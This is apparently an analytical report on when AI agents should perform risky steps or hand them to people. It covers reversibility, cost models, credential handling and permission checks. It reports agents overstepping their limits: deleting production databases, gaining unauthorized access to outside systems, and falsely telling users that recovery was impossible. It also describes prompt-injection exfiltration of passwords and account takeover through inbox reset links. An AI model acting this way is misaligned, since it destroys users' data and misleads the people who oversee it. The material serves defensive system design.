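A guard like this depends on judging reversibility correctly, and agents can get that wrong even after they have acted. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live production database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post quoted by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin said that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

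A user who believes such a message might stop looking for a backup, or overwrite it by starting again. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and adding a planning-only mode for the agent. None of these changes requires users to perform deletions themselves.

Mistaking an irreversible step for a harmless one is worse than the reverse. According to a report on a Russian security news site, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one in July 2026 and destroyed the database. Backups recovered only part of the data. Wiping a test database is usually harmless, so if a guard had asked this agent whether the step was safe, the agent would probably have said yes.

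*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows how varied the outcomes are. Its 290 public reports of agents misusing files run from February 2024 to March 2026, and 207 of them describe either actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the report made clear whether the user could recover, the results were:

| Recovery | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Easy, for example with version control | 31% |
| Possible with substantial effort, for example from backups | 29% |
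| Impossible, with partial loss | 17% |
| Impossible, with total loss | 23% |

The share of agents' file errors that are permanent is probably lower than 40%, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they quickly restored. But the reports show that similar mistakes can end very differently depending on what the user had saved. They also suggest that agents can't be relied on to report their mistakes. Where the reports recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%, in one case inventing recovery steps.

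Agents also have trouble reversing their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gives scores for avoiding accidental destruction and for a harder cleanup task, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long session without touching changes that a simulated user made in the meantime.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own changes perfectly | Kept the user's work |
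|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The improvement is large, and later models may do better. OpenAI also chose difficult cases, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary use. Even so, GPT-5.5 was much better at avoiding destruction than at cleaning up afterward. A designer who calls a step reversible because the agent could repair the damage is relying on the weaker ability, and it is safer to have a copy that the agent can't alter.

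The file-damage study proposes something close to this. Its file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them, and keeps snapshots the agent can return to. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes appeared to fit the task, but they were still in the staging area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and interrupted users less often.

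But staging can't undo a read. In the study's words, a leaked credential "cannot be unread", so YoloFS also has to control which files the agent can open.

### From irreversibility to hand-back

An irreversible step is just as final when a person performs it. If an employee manually deletes a company archive that has no backup, the client data in it is lost as permanently as if an agent had deleted it. The fact that nobody can fix a mistake afterward therefore doesn't by itself show that a person should perform the step.

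Irreversibility justifies more effort on prevention. For files, a backup or a staging area is usually enough. Holding an email in the outbox for a few minutes helps if someone might look at it in that time. A bank transfer needs a check of the recipient and the amount before the money leaves. None of these measures can make a secret private again once it is public, so the check has to come before the agent publishes anything, or preferably before it reads the secret.

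A program can slow down deletions without handing them to a person, for instance by holding every bulk deletion for a day. The delay gives people time to notice a mistake and intervene. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor destroyed a company's database in nine seconds, which leaves almost no time to do so. An employee working by hand might have stopped halfway, but a hold takes less work than having her do the deleting, and it still works when she is in a hurry.

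Handing a step back can make it less reversible. Suppose an agent works in a staging area like YoloFS's and hands a deletion to the user, who runs the command in her own terminal. If that terminal is outside the staging area, the files are deleted immediately. If the agent had run the same command, she could still have rejected the result.

The robot arm can keep pushing objects around by itself as long as a person is available to pick them up, because her presence makes its mistakes reversible. She does have to act, but only to repair those mistakes, so the arm isn't a counterexample.

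OpenAI's confirmation policy fits this analysis. The agent needs only the user's confirmation to delete something, but it hands the last step of a password change back to the user. She could redo that step a minute later, so irreversibility can't be the reason for the hand-off.

Errors do more harm when nobody can undo them, so it matters more whether the agent or the person is more likely to make one. Irreversibility therefore strengthens the case for handing a step back if the person is more reliable at it, and the case against doing so if the agent is.

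## Severity and who makes fewer errors

The severity of a step is the loss if it goes wrong. It is separate from the probability of an error and from whether anyone can undo the error. The sender of an email that misspells the recipient's name cannot undo the mistake, but it causes only a little embarrassment. An online shop can correct a wrong price in seconds, but the loss may be large if a thousand customers have already ordered. Still, being able to undo a mistake usually reduces the loss.

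In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues calculate an agent's risk by multiplying the probability that it breaks a rule by the expected severity when it does. A 1-in-10 chance of losing $100 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000 both come to $10. Whoever assigns steps to people and agents needs both the probability and the severity, but most published scales grade only severity.

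### Grading the impact of a step

Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, had trained annotators grade 4,939 actions on 193 websites:

- SAFE actions have trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as typing a review without submitting it.
- LOW actions have minor, reversible consequences for the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart.
- HIGH actions have significant or irreversible consequences, and may affect other people or carry legal, financial or ethical risks. Examples are sending an email and deleting an account.

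The HIGH grade covers irreversible actions whether or not they do much harm, so sending an email about lunch can get the same grade as deleting an account.

Zhang, Schoop and colleagues did similar work on phone apps in *From Interaction to Impact* (2024). Workshops with 12 experts produced a taxonomy of ten categories, including the effect on other users, reversibility, and what happens if someone repeats the action. Fifteen participants then recorded 250 tasks, and annotators graded the 209 complete ones by how much they would want to be involved. Annotators rated the impact minimal if they would let the agent act alone, moderate if they would want to confirm first, and significant if they would want to do the task themselves.

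These grades correspond closely to the agent acting alone, asking for approval and handing the step back. About 24% of the tasks were significant, though the participants had looked for consequential ones. In samples from two older collections of phone tasks, only 8% and 2% reached even moderate impact. The grades reflect what people want to do themselves, but someone who wants to perform a step won't necessarily do it better than the agent.

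In more recent work, *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) asked models to label 324 proposed desktop-agent actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) graded what agents did after reading hostile instructions, from L0 (no harm) to L6 (a chain of increasingly harmful actions). A program assigned the levels by fixed rules, and three language models then tried to match them.

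| Source | What the models had to predict | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three grades of impact for 209 phone tasks | 58% correct |
| Zheng and colleagues, models without special training | SAFE, LOW or HIGH | Under 60% correct |
| Zheng and colleagues, a small model trained on their data | SAFE, LOW or HIGH | 80% correct; found 76% of HIGH actions |
| Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan | Allowed, unrelated or unsafe | 79.9% correct |
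| Owiredu-Ashley | Seven levels for 188 runs | 86–97% agreement with the program, depending on the model |

The newest models do much better, but Owiredu-Ashley's task was easier in some ways. Half the runs were harmless, and the models graded actions that had already happened, whereas a check has to predict what a step will do. All three models rated every L6 chain as L4. When an agent sent a file to an outsider and then deleted the original, their ratings accounted for the leak but not for the deletion making it worse.

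Better grading doesn't guarantee safer work, either. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan gave an agent 45 ordinary tasks with a hidden hazard, such as extra files that a careless shortcut would overwrite. The agent finished 17 of them (37.8%) unsafely, and still finished 15 (33.3%) unsafely when the best model checked each action.

A severity grade also can't substitute for an amount of money. On Owiredu-Ashley's scale, deleting the only copy of a user's thesis is L3, because it affects only her, while adding a stranger to a lunch invitation is L4. Anthropic's scale for harm in real sessions again mixes severity with reversibility. It runs from 0, for a fully reversible change on the user's own machine, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. *AgentTrust* (2026) at least separates the grade from the decision whether to allow a step, warn, block it, or send it to a person or a secondary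 policy. Its system grades the step's risk from "none" to "critical".

### When hand-back costs less

Whether a person should perform a severe step depends on how often each party gets it wrong. Let

- *a* be the probability that the agent makes an error,
- *h* be the probability that the person makes one when performing the step,
- *m* be the share of the agent's errors that a reviewer misses,
- *L* be the loss from an error,
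- *r* be the cost of a review, and
- *c* be the cost of having the person perform the step.

| Arrangement | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | *aL* |
| Approval | *amL* + *r* |
| Hand-back | *hL* + *c* |

Under approval, an error does harm only if the agent makes it and the reviewer misses it, which happens with probability *am*. Hand-back is cheaper than approval when *hL* + *c* is less than *amL* + *r*, or

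$$(am-h)L > c-r$$

The left side is the expected loss that hand-back avoids, and the right side is the extra work it requires. Performing a step normally takes longer than reviewing it, so the right side is positive. If *h* is at least as large as *am*, the left side is zero or negative, and hand-back isn't justified however large the loss. When the agent and its reviewer together let fewer errors through than a person would, a larger potential loss is therefore a stronger reason to leave the step with the agent.

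Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices and gets 1% of them wrong. The employee who approves the payments misses 86.4% of the errors, the same share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved, so 0.864% of payments are still wrong after her review (*am*). If she made the payments herself, she would get 0.5% wrong. Reviewing a payment costs $1 of her time and making one costs $20. Hand-back is therefore cheaper when 0.00364 × *L* is more than $19, which means a loss of more than about $5,200 per wrong payment.

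| Loss from an error | Agent alone | Approval | Hand-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $5.00 | $5.32 | $22.50 |
| $2,000 | $20.00 | $18.28 | $30.00 |
| $20,000 | $200.00 | $173.80 | $120.00 |

For small invoices, even a $1 review costs more than it saves. Approval is cheapest for medium-sized invoices, and hand-back is cheapest for large ones.

If the employee instead gets 0.9% wrong, she is still more accurate than the agent alone but slightly less accurate than the agent with its inattentive reviewer. With a loss of $20,000 per error, hand-back costs $200 and approval $173.80. With a loss of $1 million, hand-back costs $9,020 and approval $8,641, so the extra cost of hand-back rises from $26.20 to $379.

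Hand-back also costs more if the employee errs on only 0.5% of payments but an automated check that misses 11% of the agent's errors replaces the human reviewer. The agent's errors then get through on 0.11% of payments. At a loss of $20,000 per error, that averages $22 per payment plus the small cost of running the check, compared with $120 for hand-back. The employee would have to make fewer than about one error in 900 payments to compete.

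But that comparison assumes that only the agent's work is checked. A program that compares the account number with the one on file works no matter who typed it. If the same check covers both the agent and the employee and misses 11% of each one's errors, hand-back is cheaper when (*a* − *h*)*mL* is more than *c*, which here means a loss above about $36,400. The employee's lower error rate then matters again, but it prevents fewer losses because the check already catches most errors.

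### Ordinary errors

The miss rates of 86.4% and 11% come from planted commands that were clearly dangerous. These rates may not hold for ordinary errors, which often look reasonable.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested automated checks on mistakes that agents made unprompted. They ran three coding agents on 128 tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting services. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say to remove only her own. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the check approved the deletion.

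Claude Code's check let through 13 of 24 such out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's 78 of 84 (93%). The checks also blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted actions. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that any of the three could distinguish out-of-scope actions from permitted ones. An earlier independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, also found that Claude Code's check missed far more on ambiguous tasks than Anthropic had reported, partly because it didn't monitor file edits.

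Stronger models didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues switched Claude Code's check to a stronger model, its misses on a repeat of the test fell from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer and the product treats a refusal as a block. The checks mostly lacked information, since 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the agent's tool results. After the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the checks missed only 8% to 26%.

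The next table keeps the agent's error rate at 1% and the employee's at 0.5%, and treats an automated check as free. It includes the group in Yan's study that had to answer every prompt.

| Reviewer | Errors under review | Miss rate | Loss above which hand-back is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | Planted dangerous commands | 86.4% | About $5,200 |
| Yan's participants | Actions beyond the user's request | 40.3% | None |
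| Claude Code's check | Planted dangerous commands | 11% | None |
| Claude Code's check | Out-of-scope actions, vague request | 54% | About $50,000 |
| Codex's check | Out-of-scope actions, vague request | 93% | About $4,700 |
| All three products' checks | Out-of-scope actions, limits stated | 8–26% | None |

So a company can't take one miss rate from a study and apply it to every step. If the agent is likely to misunderstand what the user wants, she may be able to prevent the error without performing the step herself. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the limits stated, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Adding one sentence to the request prevented the same errors as handing back the step would have, with much less effort, although the user has to realize the sentence is needed.

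### Chow's reject option

Pattern recognition involves the same trade-off. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a program that may decline to classify an item, such as a smudged letter on a scanned page. The program picks the most probable answer but rejects the item if the probability of being wrong exceeds a threshold, which is set by how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

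In the notation above, if the person who receives a rejected item never makes a mistake, the agent should pass it on when *aL* is more than *c*, or *a* > *c*/*L*. With a loss of $2,000 and a cost of $20, the threshold is 1%. If the person can also make mistakes, the condition becomes

$$a > h + \frac{c}{L}$$

As the loss grows, *c*/*L* shrinks toward zero, but the threshold never falls below *h*. So an agent shouldn't pass a step to someone more likely to get it wrong than it is, even when the stakes are enormous.

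Chow's rule uses each item's probability of error instead of an average. An agent might have a 0.1% chance of error on an invoice from a regular supplier and a 5% chance on one with new bank details. With *h* at 0.5% and the same costs, the threshold is 1.5%, so the agent should hand back only the second invoice. A fixed rule of reserving all payments for a human would also cost $20 for each easy invoice.

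This works only if the agent can tell which invoices are difficult. An agent that reports 99% confidence every time is well calibrated if it gets 99% right, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose between invoices. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably. The models' ability to tell their successes from their failures had generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on general assistant tasks, where it had worsened in some of the most recent models. The researchers asked for confidence after the agent had finished, but an agent deciding whether to hand back a step has to judge its confidence beforehand. Training may improve this, but for now an agent's confidence is a weak basis for deciding which severe steps it should keep.

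### Correlated errors

Multiplying reviewers' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if their mistakes are independent. If Anthropic's testers and its automated check had made independent mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but they caught 6. Those commands were apparently harder for people too, so a second reviewer added less than the separate rates would suggest. Reviewers' mistakes also overlapped when the three models all missed Owiredu-Ashley's escalating chains.

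Correlation also affects hand-back. The employee who makes a payment herself may take the amount from the agent's summary of the invoice. If the agent makes errors on 1% of payments, and 40% of those errors are misreadings that she would copy, she copies errors on 0.4% of payments and adds her own on 0.5%. Her total is 0.9%, the rate at which approval was the better choice in the earlier comparison. She can avoid the copied errors by working from the original invoice, but this takes longer and raises *c*.

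### Rare and large losses

The formula uses the average loss from an error, which can be hard to estimate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost $100 and the other costs $1 million. The average is $10,099, well above the break-even loss of $5,200. A company that examined 50 past errors would have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the expensive ones, in which case it would conclude that hand-back wasn't worthwhile.

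Severity scores can hide the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one a weight of 1, so one leaked database counts as much as four minor violations. They recognize that averages are misleading here and leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent could behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe the other 1%. Similarly, the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate phones, requires its fuller benchmark to include tasks involving money, private data or irreversible changes, however small their share, because otherwise a model that took reckless actions would score too well.

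The agent's errors may also cost more than the person's. An agent can repeat a wrong payment 500 times before anyone notices, while an employee would probably notice after a few. Hand-back then reduces the expected loss if *h* times the person's typical loss is less than *am* times the agent's, which can be true even if she makes more errors. In the case where she errs 0.9% of the time, handing her the large payments would lose less money if her mistakes cost half as much as the agent's. Limiting how many payments the agent can make in an hour would reduce the difference in typical loss without a hand-back.

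A company that couldn't survive a $1 million loss should give that loss more weight than its expected value. The extra weight favors whichever arrangement makes the loss less likely, which isn't necessarily having a person perform the step.

Whoever chooses the arrangement may not bear the loss. If an agent emails a patient's records to the wrong address, the clinic may value the mistake at $1,000 and choose approval, while the patient would value it at $50,000. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. The owners of those systems had no say in how Anthropic supervised its tests. *L* should include losses like theirs, but whoever fills in the formula has little incentive to include them.

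### Reserving a step as a precaution

Often nobody knows the error rates, especially for a new agent and a rare step. The precautionary argument for reserving such steps goes like this:

1. Nobody knows how often the agent will get this step wrong.
2. An error could be catastrophic.
3. An unnecessary hand-back costs a few minutes, but leaving out a necessary one could cause the catastrophe.
4. So a person should perform the step until there is good evidence that the agent can do it safely.

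Zheng and colleagues apply similar reasoning to automated checks. They want a check to catch nearly 100% of HIGH-risk actions, because one that catches 95% would miss 1 in 20. They consider that miss rate intolerable for financial transactions and legal commitments.

The third premise assumes the person would prevent the catastrophe, but her error rate may be unknown too. If it is higher than the agent's, reserving the step for her makes a catastrophe more likely. The demand for near-perfect detection has a related problem, because HIGH-risk actions are consequential but usually aren't mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 HIGH-risk actions and gets 1% of them wrong. A check that finds 95% of HIGH-risk actions sends 950 of the 1,000 errors to the user and misses 50. If the user then approves errors as often as Anthropic's testers did, she lets through about 821 of the 950. Perfecting the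 check would therefore help much less than improving what happens after it flags an action.

Testing can resolve some of the uncertainty. If an agent performs a step *n* times without an error, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, provided the tests resemble real use. The 384 clean runs in Yang and colleagues' experiment are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 0.8%. That isn't enough to show that the agents are better than an employee who errs 0.5% of the time, which would take about 600 clean runs. Showing that a catastrophe happens less than once in a million steps would take 3 million clean runs. For the rarest and worst losses, it may never be possible to gather the evidence that the precautionary argument requires.

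Precaution is therefore most convincing when the person has a good record and the agent has none. A bookkeeper who has made thousands of payments with few mistakes should keep making the large ones when her company installs a new agent. Meanwhile, the agent can prepare each payment without sending it or showing it to her, and the company can count how often the two disagree and who was right. After enough payments, the company will have estimates of both *a* and *h* and can decide whether she still needs to make the large payments herself. It would have to repeat at least part of the comparison whenever the vendor replaced the model.

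## Credentials and the agent's own permissions

An error rate measures how often a step goes wrong, but some steps matter even when they go right, because they decide who can act later. An agent that creates a database key without any mistake has a key to the database afterward. Several common steps have this kind of effect:

| Step | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Entering a password | Whoever typed it can sign in again |
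| Changing a password | Only those who know the new one can sign in |
| Passing an identity check | The site treats what follows as the account holder's own doing |
| Granting access or creating a key | Another person or program can act, often long after the task ends |
| Switching off a warning | Later steps go ahead without a check that might have stopped them |

### Why approval can't protect a secret

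Suppose an agent types a user's bank password into the bank's sign-in form with her permission. She approved only that one use, but the password is now in the text the model works from, and perhaps in the provider's record of the conversation, so the agent could use it anywhere. If the agent later reads a web page with hidden instructions to send the password to a stranger, the limits of her approval won't prevent the agent from obeying. She won't know to change the password unless she discovers the leak.

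Attacks like this used to work often. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) measured a 20% susceptibility to prompt injection in the updated model behind Operator, without counting a separate monitor that could pause the agent. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* now reports a success rate below 0.08% for attacks on its browser agent in internal tests. The companies used different attacks, so the two figures don't measure the improvement precisely. A real attacker can also try many times, so even a low success rate leaves some risk that the model will leak a password, unless it never receives the password.

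The user's approval can be enough when granting access doesn't involve a secret. If the agent proposes to let a colleague edit a folder, the user can check the colleague's name and the folder before saying yes, and the agent learns nothing it could reuse. A new API key is more like a password, because the website usually displays it on the screen, where the agent can read it. OpenAI's 2026 guide for developers requires only confirmation before an agent changes lasting access such as API keys, which seems too weak. The user could create the key herself and store it where the agent's software can use it but the model can't read it. Few people create keys often, so this wouldn't take much of her time.

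### Takeover mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (January 23, 2025) describes an arrangement that kept passwords and card numbers from the model. Operator ran its own browser on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI trained it to ask the user to take over when a task required a login, payment details or a CAPTCHA. The user then controlled the remote browser and typed the information herself, and Operator didn't collect or take screenshots of what she entered. Afterward, the agent continued working in the signed-in account.

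Operator's takeover mode kept the password from the agent but still let it use the site after the user had signed in. To reduce the remaining risk, OpenAI required users to watch the agent work on email and financial sites, and trained it to decline banking transactions altogether.

The 2026 guide is much more permissive. The user can pre-approve a login, and the agent may solve a CAPTCHA once she confirms. She has to take over only to finish a password change or get past safety barriers. With her consent, the agent may type a password, which removes the protection that takeover mode provided.

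The comparison isn't exact, because Operator was a research preview that OpenAI ran itself and the guide is advice to developers. But OpenAI's own products have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as always-on agents, each with its own computer. An agent can't keep working while its user is asleep if it needs her at every login page. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages, dots have been able to sign in with saved logins since December 2, 2026. The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires.

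The user still has to take over to change a password or transfer money. OpenAI has treated bank transfers in three ways: Operator declined them, the developer guide calls for confirmation of financial transactions, and dots leave them to the user. The guide's rule is the least strict, but a developer can add a stricter one.

### What replaced typing

The simplest replacement is a saved session. If the user has already signed in to a site in her own browser, an agent working in that browser can use the account without anyone entering a password. It can then do almost anything she could do there.

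A delegated token gives an agent narrower access than a password does. The user signs in on the service's own page and approves a list of permissions, and the service issues the agent's software a token, a string of characters that works only for those permissions. OAuth is the usual standard for this. A token might let an agent read a calendar but not change the account's password. It can expire, and the user can cancel it without changing her password. But tokens help only if the service offers suitable permissions, and many websites offer only a login page designed for people.

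For those sites, a password manager can fill in the form. Cohen and Culea (2026), in *1Password for Claude*, present this as a way out of the choice between giving the agent a password and stopping to do the task yourself. 1Password describes the process as follows:

1. Claude asks 1Password for a login to a particular site and may give a reason.
2. 1Password's desktop app shows the request to the user, who chooses a saved login and approves or refuses.
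3. The app sends the login, encrypted, to 1Password's browser extension.
4. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in the form, submits it and checks that the submission went through.
5. If it failed, the extension clears the form before Claude looks again.

The extension discards the login when the task ends, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first. A new agent session needs a new approval. In October 2026, 1Password (2026) announced a broader version and said it was working with Meta, OpenAI and others as well as Anthropic.

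Having a password manager fill in the login can be safer than having the user type the password. A hijacked agent could open a fake copy of the bank's website and hand control back to the user at the login form. If she didn't check the address, she would give her password to the attacker. The password manager fills in a login only on the website it was saved for. The reason for handing back a login was to keep the password from the agent, and a separate program can now do that with only the user's approval.

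Withholding the password from an agent doesn't limit what it can do once it's signed in. 1Password says its guarantees don't cover the agent's behavior once a session exists, and the nine-hour limit applies to the stored login, not to the website's session. Withholding the password still helps, because the agent can't sign in again later or try the same password elsewhere. Many sites also ask for the old password before accepting a new one, so an agent that has only the session can't change the password there.

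### The rules for Claude and Gemini in Chrome

Anthropic and Google both publish rules for agents that work in the Chrome browser. Anthropic lists prohibited actions in its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and on its safety page. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists steps the agent may ask the user to take over.

| Step | Operator, January 2025 | OpenAI's guide, 2026 | Claude in Chrome | Gemini in Chrome |
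|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in | User takes over | Pre-approval can be enough | 1Password can fill in the login with approval | Google Password Manager can sign in with permission; in a remote browser, the user signs in |
| Solving a CAPTCHA | User takes over | Agent asks first | Prohibited | No specific rule |
| Creating an account | No specific rule | No specific rule | Prohibited | User takes over |
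| Granting access | No specific rule | Agent asks first | Agent needs explicit permission | No specific rule |
| Paying | User enters payment details and approves the order | Agent asks first | Prohibited | User takes over |
| Finishing a password change | No specific rule | User takes over | No specific rule | No specific rule |

A prohibition also leaves the step to the user, but the agent refuses it instead of handing it over. Google instead gives the user one button to take over the task and another to give it back. Google's wording is looser than the table suggests, since it says Gemini "may" ask the user to take over. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) says that before a purchase or another sensitive action, the agent will try to pause and then either get permission or ask the user to complete the step. Google doesn't commit to one of these two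 safeguards.

Anthropic's two pages also disagree. The permissions guide lets Claude enter potentially sensitive information with explicit permission, while the safety page prohibits it from entering sensitive data. The guide also describes a mode in which Claude never pauses to ask, but says granting authorizations requires explicit permission in every mode. A user can't tell from this whether Claude would stop before connecting a new app to her account.

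### Separation of privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described the principle of separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because different people, programs or organizations can hold the keys. No single accident or breach of trust is then enough to open it. Safe-deposit boxes work this way, with one key for the customer and another for the bank.

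An agent that can widen its own access can approve its own requests. Suppose an agent needs permission to open each application on a computer, and the prompt appears on a screen the agent controls. If the agent can click "Allow", the prompt offers no protection. Every system of human approval therefore depends on reserving at least one step for a human, which is the approval itself.

OpenAI applies this to Codex, its coding agent, when Codex operates a Mac. Codex can't authenticate as an administrator or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts. It also can't operate Codex itself or a terminal, the window where people type commands. With a terminal, it could get around the restrictions and approval rules that apply to its own commands. These limits apply even when Codex has a good reason for more access.

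The second approval can come from a model instead of a person. Parker describes a separate model in Chrome that can veto each action the agent proposes. It receives information about the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. This is a sensible way to check whether a click serves the user's task. It is less suitable for deciding whether the user wants the agent to have more permissions, because the model doesn't have that information unless she has stated it.

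A person who approves nearly every prompt isn't much of a check on the agent's access. Requests for wider access should therefore be rare, and a program outside the agent's control should present them and name exactly what the agent would receive. 1Password's design comes close to this: it treats the agent's stated reason as an untrusted claim, shows the request in its own app, and removes its buttons from any page the agent is operating. But it fills in one-time codes as well as passwords. Sites require both so that a thief who has only one can't log in. Since a single approval releases both, much depends on how carefully the user reads the prompt.

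The same principle explains why OpenAI leaves the last step of a password change to the user. If an agent chose and submitted the new password, it might hold the only copy, and the user would be locked out until she recovered the account. If she types the password herself, she keeps control of the account. A password manager could also keep her in control, without her typing anything, by generating the new password, saving it for her and hiding it from the model. Android Authority reports that Chrome can already change compromised passwords automatically on supported websites, and that a test version lets Gemini handle weak and reused ones, although the reporter's attempt ended in an error.

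### An agent with access to the inbox

Email is a hard case for all of these rules, because most websites let people reset a forgotten password by email. An agent that can read the user's inbox could take over her account at an online shop like this:

1. It clicks "Forgot password" on the shop's sign-in page and enters her address.
2. It reads the shop's message and opens the link.
3. It chooses a new password and submits it.

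An agent that follows OpenAI's rule stops during the third step and hands the form to the user. A hijacked agent wouldn't stop unless the surrounding software blocked the form, and it could also send the link to an attacker, who would complete the form on another computer. Some sites email a link or code that signs the person in directly, so there is no password field to reserve for the user. Limiting the agent's token to reading mail doesn't prevent any of this, since the agent only has to read the message to get the link or code.

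The user who asked an agent to secure her hacked email account kept that account's password to herself. But she let the agent into the inbox, which gave it a way into every other account that uses that address for recovery.

A second check makes an emailed link much less useful to a thief than it is at a shop that resets a password for anyone with the link. In November 2026, 1Password (2026) disclosed that an attacker had used an employee's GitHub account to copy customer data. *1Password says user data leaked in hack attack* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the data included security tokens from some account-recovery emails. The tokens alone couldn't unlock an account, because the attacker would also have had to pass another check, such as single sign-on. The attacker never reached the encrypted vaults.

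The user can also limit which mail the agent receives. *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) explains how to give Meta's Muse agent a separate address, so that it receives specific messages instead of the whole inbox. Reset links still go only to the user. This suits an agent that books travel from forwarded confirmations, but not one that has to search the inbox for signs of a break-in.

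For such a task, it is better to secure the user's other accounts. OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting turns off password sign-in, emailed codes and recovery by email. The user signs in with a physical security key or a passkey, a cryptographic key that typically stays on her device or in her password manager. Nobody can then get into that account by reading her mail. But she could lose the account if she loses those keys and her recovery keys, and she would have to find a similar setting on every site that matters.

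According to Google, Gemini in Chrome also restricts its activity to websites relevant to the task, which could keep an agent buying shoes out of the user's webmail. This wouldn't help when the task is handling the user's email. If the user's other accounts still accept password resets by email, the step that most needs the user's attention is giving the agent access to the inbox. Having the user enter passwords later is too late, because the agent can already open the reset emails.

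### Human checks that keep out competitors

Websites use human checks for more than protecting their users. A CAPTCHA can stop thieves from trying thousands of stolen passwords, but it can also stop a rival company's shopping agent from comparing prices. An online shop with its own assistant could let that assistant through and put a puzzle in front of every other agent. People who used other agents would have to keep solving puzzles without being any safer. If agents always hand these checks back to people, websites can decide which agents are convenient to use.

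OpenAI's list supports part of this objection. It groups paywalls with HTTPS warnings as safety barriers that only the user may bypass, though HTTPS warnings protect the user and paywalls protect publishers' income. The list also lets an agent solve a CAPTCHA after the user confirms, so OpenAI evidently doesn't think the user's safety depends on solving it in person. Anthropic is stricter, prohibiting Claude from bypassing CAPTCHAs and holding users responsible for respecting sites' restrictions on automated access.

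A site's operator may have a legitimate reason to exclude agents, such as the load they put on the servers, and an agent that solves a CAPTCHA misleads the operator about who is using the site. Handing the CAPTCHA to the user hardly fixes this, because she proves that a person is present and the agent then does everything the operator was trying to prevent. If the agent identified itself openly, the operator could at least decide whether to admit it.

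One way to decide whether an agent should be able to pass a check unaided is to consider what the user would lose if a thief passed it. A thief who passed a bank's identity check might empty the user's account, so the agent shouldn't be able to pass it unaided, even where payment law doesn't require the check. If a thief got past the puzzle in front of a public price list, he would only learn the prices, so the user gains no protection by solving it herself.

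## Physical contact and surgical robots

A step that touches a person's body can do damage at once, whereas a stolen password does its damage later, when somebody uses it. Many people would reserve physical steps of this kind for a human, however skilled the machine became. Surgery is a good test of that rule because machines have been operating on patients for decades. Many of these machines follow a fixed plan and are barely agents, so their record can't show that a learned system is safe to operate on anyone. It does show whether physical contact alone has kept surgeons from handing over the work.

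### Levels of surgical autonomy

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy, which later studies have adapted in various ways.

| Level | What the robot does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Copies the surgeon's movements, perhaps on a smaller scale | Makes every movement |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restrains the tool | Keeps continuous control |
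| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a specific task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task, shows where it should go, watches and intervenes if needed |
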